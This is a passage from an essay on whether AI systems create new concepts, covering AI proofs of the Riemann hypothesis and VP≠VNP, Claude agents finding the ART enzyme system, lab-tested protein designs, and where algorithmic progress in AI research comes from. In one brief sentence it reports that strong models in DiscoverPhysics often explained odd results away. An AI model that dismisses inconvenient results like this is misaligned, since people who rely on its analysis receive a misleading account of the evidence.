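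Many theorems in computer science have the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, then this other problem has no fast algorithm". These theorems are still true, but they are no longer a reason to think that the other problem is hard. Researchers now have to ask again, one problem at a time, whether a fast algorithm exists. The hypothesis would score very high on Schapiro and colleagues' measure, which counts how much relies on an assumption.

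The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does well on the first part of the working test, because it removes an assumption that a large area of research had built on. The fit is imperfect, since computer scientists had always called the assumption a hypothesis, and a few, such as Ryan Williams, had openly doubted a stronger version of it. More importantly, the refutation is an algorithm, and it leaves the concepts of an algorithm and its running time unchanged. Lobachevsky got a new geometry to explore when he dropped the parallel postulate, but dropping the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes an explanation without replacing it, and someone still has to work out which problems are hard and why. A test that looks only at dropped assumptions and later use therefore has a weakness, because a result can reorganise a field without containing a new concept.

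### Determinants and permanents

Every square table of numbers has a determinant and a permanent. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. For larger tables, the definitions also differ only in their signs:

$$\det A = \sum_{\sigma} \operatorname{sgn}(\sigma) \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)} \qquad \operatorname{perm} A = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

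Each $\sigma$ is a way of picking one entry from every row and every column, and $\operatorname{sgn}(\sigma)$ is either $1$ or $-1$. A table with 20 rows has more than two quintillion such choices. Computers can still find its determinant with a few thousand multiplications, because adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged. This shortcut doesn't work for the permanent, because the same step changes its value. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured, in effect, that no other shortcut for the permanent exists. The conjecture is usually written VP ≠ VNP, where VP is roughly the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate with a modest number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a class that also includes the permanent.

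On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the conjecture, both with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Nearly everyone had expected the conjecture to be true, so the proofs didn't overturn an assumption.

A new concept is more likely in a proof like this than in a new algorithm. Someone who finds a fast method only has to present it, but proving that none exists requires identifying a property that every short calculation has and the permanent lacks. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni started a research programme in 2001 to look for such a property in the symmetries of the two formulas. If the property in the AI proofs also works for other hard problems, it would be a good candidate for a new basic concept. In early December it was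 too soon to know, because the proofs were less than two weeks old.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) compares the primes to a random process in which each number $x$ is prime with probability $1/\ln x$. If the hypothesis is true, the count of primes up to $n$ is about as close to its expected value as a random count would be, within roughly $\sqrt{n}$. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the standard smooth estimate is too high by 38,263, which is less than the square root of a trillion, a million.

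Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeros of a function called zeta. Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes, and a zero with real part $\beta$ adds a wave that grows like $x^{\beta}$. The hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have real part ½, so none of the waves grows faster than $\sqrt{x}$. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results by assuming it. The proof confirms all of these results, so number theorists can keep them. The refutation of the hypothesis about 3-SAT had almost the opposite effect on computer science.

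An AI system had already proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. On 6 October OpenAI released 377 results, one of which showed that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line where Riemann thought they all were. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a result to need new concepts, but the proof instead uses hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Because experts have worked through the proof, it is the best evidence available on what AI systems do when they solve a very hard problem in number theory, and it points clearly to combinational novelty.

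### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the full Riemann Hypothesis with an unreleased Claude model. The proof also covers a broader version, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's explanation of the central idea, which derives from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov.

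Stepanov was working on a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, where the task is to show that a curve doesn't have too many points. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at every one of the $N$ points. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, so $N$ can't exceed $d$. That bound is too weak, but Stepanov made his polynomial touch zero to a high order $m$ at each point, as $x^2$ does to order 2 at $x=0$. Each point then counts $m$ times, so

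$$N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

For ordinary primes, nothing obvious plays the part of $m$. Mathematicians find the order of a zero by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, a decades-old way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one extra order of vanishing. Claude proposed chaining about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts to handle the primes up to $X$, or about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians.

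*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three steps:

1. The chains of lifts, together with other modern number theory, show that a certain weighted sum over the primes stays below $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ throughout some very long stretches of numbers, however small $\varepsilon$ is.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would break that bound. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the sum rise to about $x^{0.6}$, which is too high once $\varepsilon$ is less than about 0.011.
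3. The zeta function has a known symmetry that pairs each zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

The last two steps use methods that mathematicians already understood well. If the proof contains a new concept, it is almost certainly in the first step.

People contributed more to this result than to most of the year's other AI results. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right equivalent for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude far outpaced him. According to Quanta Magazine, the result does seem to have required his expertise. By contrast, OpenAI got most of its 377 October results from a single prompt each, according to the summary of Quanta's coverage in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026). So a human supplied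 at least part of the guiding analogy, but the step that impressed Alpöge most came from Claude.

### The human-written draft

On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo wrote it without AI, and it is unrelated to the AI proof, although some reports treated it as a readable counterpart. He had worked on it for 12 years, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before making it public. About eight hours later, Torres notes, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Masullo says the draft is far from ready.

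APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) explains that the mathematician Alain Connes had found a formula linking primes to zeros that worked for any finite number of primes, and Masullo tried to extend it to all of them. Others had measured closeness between functions very finely, so that every zero showed up in the formula. Masullo chose a much coarser measure, under which only the zeros in a narrow strip around Riemann's line show up, and concluded that the hypothesis is really a fact about topology. Unlike the AI proof, his draft doesn't prove the hypothesis, but if its argument worked, it would change what mathematicians think the hypothesis is about. That is closer to what Lobachevsky did than anything experts have yet found in the AI proof.

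### Checked but not yet readable

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. At first he said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

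The code was enough to settle correctness within a day. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently listed four checks for any such proof: that the formal statement matches the real conjecture, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran these checks and certified the proof on 21 November. Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he also checked it with a second, independently written program, which verified all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

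None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". A written account released alongside a checked proof wouldn't necessarily help. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow didn't match its written proof, so checking the Lean proof didn't show that the written argument was right.

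Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results announced on 20 November by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first because people can read it. The Navier–Stokes proof came second because its strategy is clear but it still needs to be written up properly, and the Riemann proof came last.

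Mathematicians have made quick progress on it since. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. This is more than 200 times shorter than the original, so the original's length was not a sign of conceptual depth. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, though it still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the central arithmetic bound. The readable accounts so far cover the parts that mathematicians already knew how to do, and leave out roughly the parts where a new concept would be.

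All three projects are attempts to shorten or explain the proof. None uses it to prove something else, which the second part of the working test requires. But two weeks is a very short time compared with the forty years it took for non-Euclidean geometry.

### New concepts or new connections?

*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* argues that Claude succeeded through breadth. In it, Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between steps that joined two different fields, 29%. The comparison included Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is famous for connecting distant areas. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, warns that a program did the sorting, mostly from the names of files and results, and that the first version of the proof was full of unnecessary material. Still,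 the figures are roughly what one would expect if Claude's advantage was that it had read so widely.

Zador adds that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He recalls that Tao said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The proof may well have made such a connection. In October Tao still thought the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050.

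Zador also compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search through chess positions. That comparison seems less apt, because Alpöge and Claude used an analogy with Stepanov's argument to guide what they looked for.

The long chain of theta lifts is the most likely candidate for a new concept. Mathematicians have long wanted something like differentiation for whole numbers, because it would let them carry over many arguments about polynomials. If such chains provide a general substitute, people could use it on other problems, and would probably name it and teach it to students. It may also turn out to be a trick that works only for this problem. Both lifts and Stepanov's method are old, so the proof looks combinational if judged only by its ingredients, but Descartes's coordinates could once have been described that way too.

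Some number theorists are hopeful. Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano have discussed what the new ideas could make possible in their field. Yates calls the proof mathematics' "Move 37 moment". The comparison also fits in a way he may not have intended, because AlphaGo's move was surprising but only exploratory.

De Toffoli and Duede doubt that a proof nobody understands is worth much. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that people must be able to share and understand a proof, and that it must give them insight. By that definition, Alpöge and Claude hadn't yet proved anything on 20 November. This resembles the dispute over whether a machine deserves to be called creative. De Toffoli and Duede may be right about what mathematicians should value, but the hundreds of theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis are now secure, whether or not the code that secured them is called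 a proof. Their objection is strongest when applied to concepts, because a concept can't change how anyone thinks until someone grasps it.

### Solving problems and building theories

Mathematicians often distinguish between solving problems and building theories. The theorem that Stepanov worked on shows how loosely the two are connected. André Weil rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry to prove it in the 1940s. His work led to further conjectures. Alexander Grothendieck developed an even larger theory to prove them, and Pierre Deligne used it to prove the last one in 1974. Meanwhile, Stepanov had found a way to prove many cases of Weil's original theorem with little more than polynomials.

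So mathematicians reached much the same result both by building a theory and without one. A theorem's importance is therefore a poor guide to whether its proof contains new concepts, and we can't infer from the fame of the Riemann hypothesis whether Claude had any. The AI proof also derives from Stepanov's argument rather than Weil's, which is suggestive.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, made a similar distinction after OpenAI announced an earlier group of results in August. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he said, "We still haven't solved math", and added that OpenAI's model wasn't building new branches of mathematics. AI systems have since solved much harder problems, but nobody has yet identified a new branch that they built.

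AI might even reduce the supply of new concepts for a while. Mathematicians have often developed theories because they were stuck on a problem, as Weil was. Tao (2026) warned in September that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He argued that the answer has little practical value because engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well without it. Most of the benefit would have come from what people learned while trying to solve the problem.

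As a remedy, Tao proposes that mathematicians give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he says the most valuable part is when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". New concepts often appear at this stage, because someone explaining a long argument has to decide which of its parts deserve names. AI systems already do some of this work. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof, and Rubinstein used Claude for his guide. If a new concept emerges from the proof, it may be hard to tell whether a person or a machine came up with it.

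People posed all four of the problems, between 1859 and the late 1990s. The closest to an exception came in August, when someone at Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic calls an unintended byproduct. It offered to write the result up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Riemann came upon his hypothesis in a similar way, while trying to count primes. He noticed that the zeros seemed to lie on a line, made some "fleeting vain attempts" at a proof, and put the question aside because he didn't need the answer. If an AI system posed a question that occupied mathematicians for even a tenth as long as his has, that would be better evidence of theory-building than any of these proofs.

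## What has AI discovered about the physical world, and who supplied the observations?

AI systems have made several discoveries about nature, mostly by working on observations that people had already recorded. Biology and physics are better than mathematics for testing whether discovery requires contact with the world, because a program can check a proof by logic alone, but finding out what an enzyme does also takes observations.

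### A pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory, an enzyme system it named ART. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude agents found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". ART occurs in phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a gene for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) and, beside it, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The row resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

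Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why they thought a language model might help biologists search large DNA databases. The programs biologists use look for features chosen in advance, so they miss oddities nobody specified. Experts catch some of these when they look through the results, but they can't keep up with databases that double in size every four years.

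*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. The researchers set this goal in a single brief. One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They collected about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and sent 19 reports to people.

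An agent found ART during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it worked out how many repeats there were and looked for anything similar among known systems and in published papers. In DiscoverPhysics, by contrast, strong models often explained odd results away. The ART agents had an advantage, though, because their instructions were to look for something new.

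Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Other researchers had already published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. In those data, a quarter of an hour after infection, up to 8% of the phage's RNA consisted of these short pieces. That abundance suggests that they do something, but nobody yet knows what, and nobody has shown that the enzyme is active.

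### How much of the discovery was Claude's?

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review* about biologists who objected to the announcement. One of them, Lucas Harrington, argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

The history of CRISPR supports him. A Japanese team noticed its repeats in 1987 while studying a neighbouring gene. In 2005 three teams found that the sequences between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested that bacteria keep a record of past infections. In 2007 researchers at the food company Danisco confirmed this by inserting pieces of viral DNA between the repeats, which made the bacteria resistant to those viruses. The idea that bacteria have an immune memory changed biology, and it came almost twenty years after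 the pattern was noticed. ART is roughly where CRISPR was in 1987. But the 2005 step consisted mostly of comparing sequences in databases, which Claude agents can do, and only the 2007 step needed live bacteria.

The magazine also reports a broader objection that it is misleading to present an AI system as the discoverer, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. Much of this is true of ART, since other people had collected the samples, sequenced the DNA, identified the enzyme and measured the infected bacteria. In Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the biologist Ilya Finkelstein says such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", and notes that four of the six people who wrote the paper are senior molecular biologists.

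Einstein also relied on other people's measurements and never tested himself whether lead and wood fall equally fast. If using other people's work means that Claude discovered nothing, the same is true of most scientists. A forecast of automation depends on which inputs a machine could replace, regardless of who deserves the credit. Here, the samples and laboratory work were probably the hardest to replace.

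Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his unpublished doctoral work had already described the pattern. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. Recul reports that he doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove it was used. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic denies having learned from his conversations. If Mestre is right about the dates, his position is like Gauss's, who had worked on non-Euclidean geometry before Bolyai but kept it to himself. The pattern could still have been new to Claude if nothing from Mestre's account reached the model.

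### Designs that laboratories have tested

Unlike ART, which began with an observation, some AI work begins with a prediction that a laboratory then tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) describes a project in which two Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets. Drugs often work by binding to a protein. Each design is a narrow hypothesis that a protein nobody has ever made will bind to a particular target.

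Claude used existing protein-design software, and two outside laboratories tested the designs. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs worked, or about 27%, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects. At least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets, with an average of 88 designs per target. If all the targets had been equally easy, the chance of 88 failures in a row would have been about one in a trillion, so the remaining target must have been much harder for these methods.

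Programs have also designed physics experiments. The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues wrote PyTheus, which looks for arrangements of optical equipment that produce a given quantum state. They used it to look for ways to entangle two photons that have never met, so that measurements on the two are more strongly correlated than classical physics allows. The standard method starts with two entangled pairs. PyTheus found an arrangement that doesn't need them, and physicists in Nanjing built it and reported in 2024 that it worked. The arrangement relies on an effect that physicists had known since the early 1990s, which occurs when it is impossible to tell which crystal a photon came from.

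In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should outperform the best human design for a planned upgrade. One design added a ring several kilometres long. The physicists took months to understand that the ring reduced quantum noise by a principle Russian theorists had described decades earlier. Nobody has built these detectors, but the simulation is fairly trustworthy because physicists know the laws of optics well. Because the simulation relies on those known laws, the search could find new arrangements but not new laws, which makes it exploratory in Boden's terms.

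### Prediction without theory

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Michael Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI's contributions to physics are following the history of human physics in reverse. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from recurring cycles, without knowing any laws. Kepler then found equations that fitted the planets' movements, and Newton found principles from which those equations followed. Early AI programs, such as BACON and Eureqa, looked for explicit equations in data. Recent successes, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, are neural networks that predict very accurately without producing explicit laws.

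They think this matters because a scientific revolution can happen when a theory with stated assumptions runs into a crisis and someone changes an assumption. A neural network that makes a bad prediction is simply retrained. They divide discoveries into new solutions or devices, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. They list examples by AI for the first two kinds, but only a question mark for the third.

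The trend that Shalyt and colleagues describe is partly a result of which systems became famous, and they acknowledge that it reflects people's incentives and choices rather than a law of AI. GraphCast, for example, forecasts the weather because its developers built it to do that. The more recent cases fit the trend less well, because language models can write out what they find. An ART agent described its pattern in a report that biologists could check, and physicists could study the detector designs until they understood them. The list of new equations and laws also includes formulas that language models found for particle collisions.

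The protein binders fit better, since a design can work without teaching anyone much about why proteins stick together. ART doesn't really fit anywhere, because it is an unexplained fact rather than a law or a prediction. None of the cases removes the question mark, however, because each added a thing, a design or a formula to an existing framework, and none introduced a principle that other scientists have used to rebuild a field.

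Shalyt and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI systems will develop mathematics that they can't explain to people, and that insisting on explanations would only slow them down. People would then struggle even to recognise a revolution, but they could perhaps look for a sudden drop in the amount of information needed to predict many different things.

### Observations without a body

All the successful systems depended on observations. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. GraphCast learned from a record of past weather that meteorologists had produced by combining measurements with a physics-based simulation, so its predictions relied indirectly on physical theory even though GraphCast itself did not use any.

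None of this shows that a discoverer needs a body. People can't feel a DNA sequence either. Biologists work from a file of letters produced by a machine, and a language model can work from the same file. Einstein tested general relativity in November 1915 by calculating the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured decades earlier. He needed their observations but didn't have to make them himself.

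The word "embodied" adds to the confusion. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Science*, argue that AI systems need to take part in physical experiments before they can carry out long scientific projects on their own. They call a system embodied if it receives signals directly from instruments, can act on the equipment, and stores the results. A system connected to a furnace and an X-ray machine could meet this definition. This is interactive experience in the physical world, but it has little to do with the remembered sensations of falling that matter to Zahavy.

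Their best argument is that records leave things out. A table of results doesn't show that an instrument was drifting or that somebody repeated a failed run, and a system that sees only the table can't go back and measure again. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 because he noticed that bacteria had died around a patch of mould on a spoiled plate. A laboratory that recorded only successful cultures would have lost that observation. Cameras could capture much of this if somebody installed them and kept the pictures. A human theorist who never visits the laboratory has the same disadvantage as such a system.

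### How a robotic laboratory closes the loop

In a closed loop, a system proposes a hypothesis, robots test it, and the system uses the result to decide what to try next. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes inorganic powders, is a well-known example:

1. Researchers choose compounds that calculations predict to be stable.
2. A program trained on published recipes suggests ingredients and a temperature.
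3. Robots mix the powders, heat them and put the product into an X-ray machine.
4. Another program estimates from the X-ray pattern how much of the product is the intended compound.
5. If it is less than half, the system uses what it has learned about the reactions to choose a different recipe.

In 2023, A-Lab's developers reported that the robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists reanalysed the X-ray patterns and concluded that it had made no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the reported successes were known compounds whose atoms were mixed at random instead of arranged in the predicted regular pattern. The robots had done real experiments, but the automated analysis had misidentified the products.

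Zhuang and colleagues also point out that when an experiment fails, laboratories of this kind adjust numbers such as the temperature but don't reconsider the hypothesis. Language models can reconsider it, though people usually have to run their experiments. In 2025 a system called Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed treating a common cause of blindness by helping cells in the eye to clear away debris. People tested the drugs it suggested, and one of them helped. Robin then developed its hypothesis further by proposing an experiment to find out why. People ran that experiment too, and Robin's analysis of the results pointed to a gene that helps cells get rid of fats.

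A loop adds something that a larger pile of published data may not contain. Bayes' rule says how far data $D$ should shift the odds between two hypotheses:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Suppose that ART's short RNAs either guide the enzyme to a target, as in CRISPR, or are just templates for it to copy. Both hypotheses predict that the phage makes plenty of RNA, so the published 8% figure makes the first ratio on the right close to 1 and hardly changes the odds. Someone could instead alter the repeats and see whether the enzyme acts somewhere else, which only the guide hypothesis predicts. A system that can request this experiment may learn more from it than from a thousand further measurements of the amount of RNA.

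### When testing sets the pace

If a project takes $R$ rounds, one after another, its total time is

$$T = R\,(t_{\text{think}} + t_{\text{test}})$$

With ten rounds, a week of thinking and four weeks of testing per round, the project takes 50 weeks. A system that thinks instantly reduces this only to 40 weeks. If its ideas are also good enough to need only four rounds, the project takes 16 weeks. Better ideas therefore help much more than faster ones, but they can't reduce $R$ below one or make bacteria grow faster. Laboratories can test many designs at once, as they did with the protein binders, but only if no design depends on another's results.

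AI can also shorten the work around a test, though the measurement still has to happen. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude analysed a chemical sample and wrote it up in under 25 minutes, whereas the laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes tests in medicine as slow, expensive and only partly informative. A trial of whether a drug helps people survive for five years takes at least five years, however good the hypothesis. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead, such as tumour size, but they first need long trials to show that the sign predicts survival.

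Physics has had similar delays. In 1911, Einstein predicted the angle by which the Sun would bend passing starlight, but astronomers could check it only during a total eclipse. Rain spoiled an attempt in Brazil in 1912, and the outbreak of the First World War stopped a German expedition to Crimea in 1914. By the time British astronomers succeeded in 1919, Einstein had completed his theory and doubled the predicted angle, so a clear sky in 1912 might have seemed to prove him wrong.

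## Does AI research depend on leaps that need experience?

Most AI experiments are programs, so researchers don't have to wait for an eclipse or for bacteria to grow. The largest training runs do take months, but an AI agent can start a run, follow it and read the results without a body. If AI research has a limit of the kind sceptics describe, it probably comes from the need for interactive or professional experience.

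### The tasks of AI research

Suppose a company's training runs keep failing because the loss suddenly jumps. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.) Fixing this takes several kinds of work:

| Task | In this example | Experience it could need |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Deciding that the jumps are worth a month's work | Professional, perhaps felt |
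| Forming a hypothesis | Guessing that a few odd documents change the model too much | Professional |
| Coding | Writing code that limits the size of each change | Interactive |
| Running experiments | Training small models with and without the limit | Interactive |
| Interpreting results | Judging whether a slightly worse final loss is due to the limit or to chance | Both interactive and professional |
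| Changing direction | Dropping the documents and suspecting a faulty chip | Both interactive and professional |

Felt experience appears only in the first row, because people sometimes question a working framework when something about it bothers them. AI research usually has a score that everybody already wants to improve, so a system can find plenty to do without being bothered by anything.

None of these tasks needs a body, but some other parts of AI research do. Technicians install the chips, robotics researchers need robots, and developers who want a pleasant chatbot need people to say which answers they like. People can express those preferences as ratings, so the system doing the research doesn't need to share them.

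*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two ways AI research differs from most sciences. Researchers can train systems directly on the measures they use to judge them, whereas doctors can't run a treatment against a benchmark thousands of times. AI researchers also build the things they study. As a result, the field can improve its systems for years without a mature theory of why they work. This way of making progress suits a machine that generates candidates and keeps the best ones. It also means AI research may need new concepts less often than physics does.

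### A few large ideas or many small ones?

Researchers often measure the value of an algorithmic idea by how much computing it saves. If the old method needs computing $C$ to reach some level of performance and the new one needs $C/f$, the gain is $f$. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model algorithms improved by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas produced the 22,000-fold saving in computing. They trained small models, removing one improvement at a time, and found that most improvements saved less than half the computing. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for improvements they hadn't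 tested, the total was still under 100, far short of 22,000.

They then trained models of several sizes and found that the gain from one change grew with the amount of computing. This was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers. A mathematical analysis suggested that another change, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, also matters more at large scales. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the gains look like this:

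| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply together, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. On this measure, a single idea accounts for nearly three-quarters of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. They conclude that progress comes in bursts and that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new designs.

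The second-largest gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated how developers should divide computing power between making a model bigger and training it on more text, and they put too much into making it bigger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Other researchers later traced the error partly to the small size of the test models and to parameters that Kaplan's team hadn't counted. Correcting it took careful measurement but no new concept.

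The transformer's gain is also unusual in that it kept growing after 2017. Relative to LSTMs, it grew by about 63% a year while computing budgets grew 4.1-fold. If $f$ grows as a power of $C$, these figures imply

$$f(C) \propto C^{k}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 1.63}{\ln 4.1} \approx 0.35$$

so ten times more computing roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. A company could therefore train the same kind of transformer with more computing every year and show exponential algorithmic progress, measured against LSTMs, without having had a single new idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a related conclusion about automation. If better algorithms pay off only at larger scales, a sudden improvement in algorithms from automated research would still have to wait for more computing.

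The 72% figure is less certain than it looks. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures rest on a long extrapolation. The two largest changes still received most of the credit, though, when Gundlach and colleagues varied their assumptions. A factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained, which they say could come from better data or a long tail of small ideas. The period also starts in 2012, so it leaves out the field's larger shift from hand-written rules to networks that learn.

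Older studies found smoother progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 survey of chess, Go, physics simulation and other areas of computing, where improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over several years. Those areas may differ from language modelling. The smoothness could also be misleading, since steady growth in computing power can turn the gains from one large idea into a smooth curve.

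Small ideas can still add up quickly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. This took 77 records, each about 4% faster than the last on average. AI agents had set four of the official records by April 2026. An automated researcher that found only small improvements like these would still be valuable. But the model's size is fixed and small, so an idea that helps only at large scales couldn't set a record.

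### Was the transformer a leap?

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. It processes a text one word at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, so it can easily lose information from much earlier in the text. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a similar translation network, which let the network use every word of the original sentence as it translated. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, removed the word-by-word processing, kept attention, and called the result the transformer.

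In a transformer, each word $i$ has a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them lists of numbers. The network compares the word's query with every key and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query vector, and $w_{ij}$ is the attention weight on word $j$ when the network processes word $i$. The network doesn't have to finish one word before starting the next, so during training a chip can process the whole text at once.

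The transformer was combinational in its ingredients. Attention was three years old, and most of the other parts came from recent papers. But the transformer also dropped the assumption that a network should process language in order, and most of the field has since built on it, so it meets the working test for transformational novelty fairly well. Arguably, the assumption was already weakening. A month earlier, researchers at Facebook had published a translation network that used a technique from image recognition and didn't process language in order.

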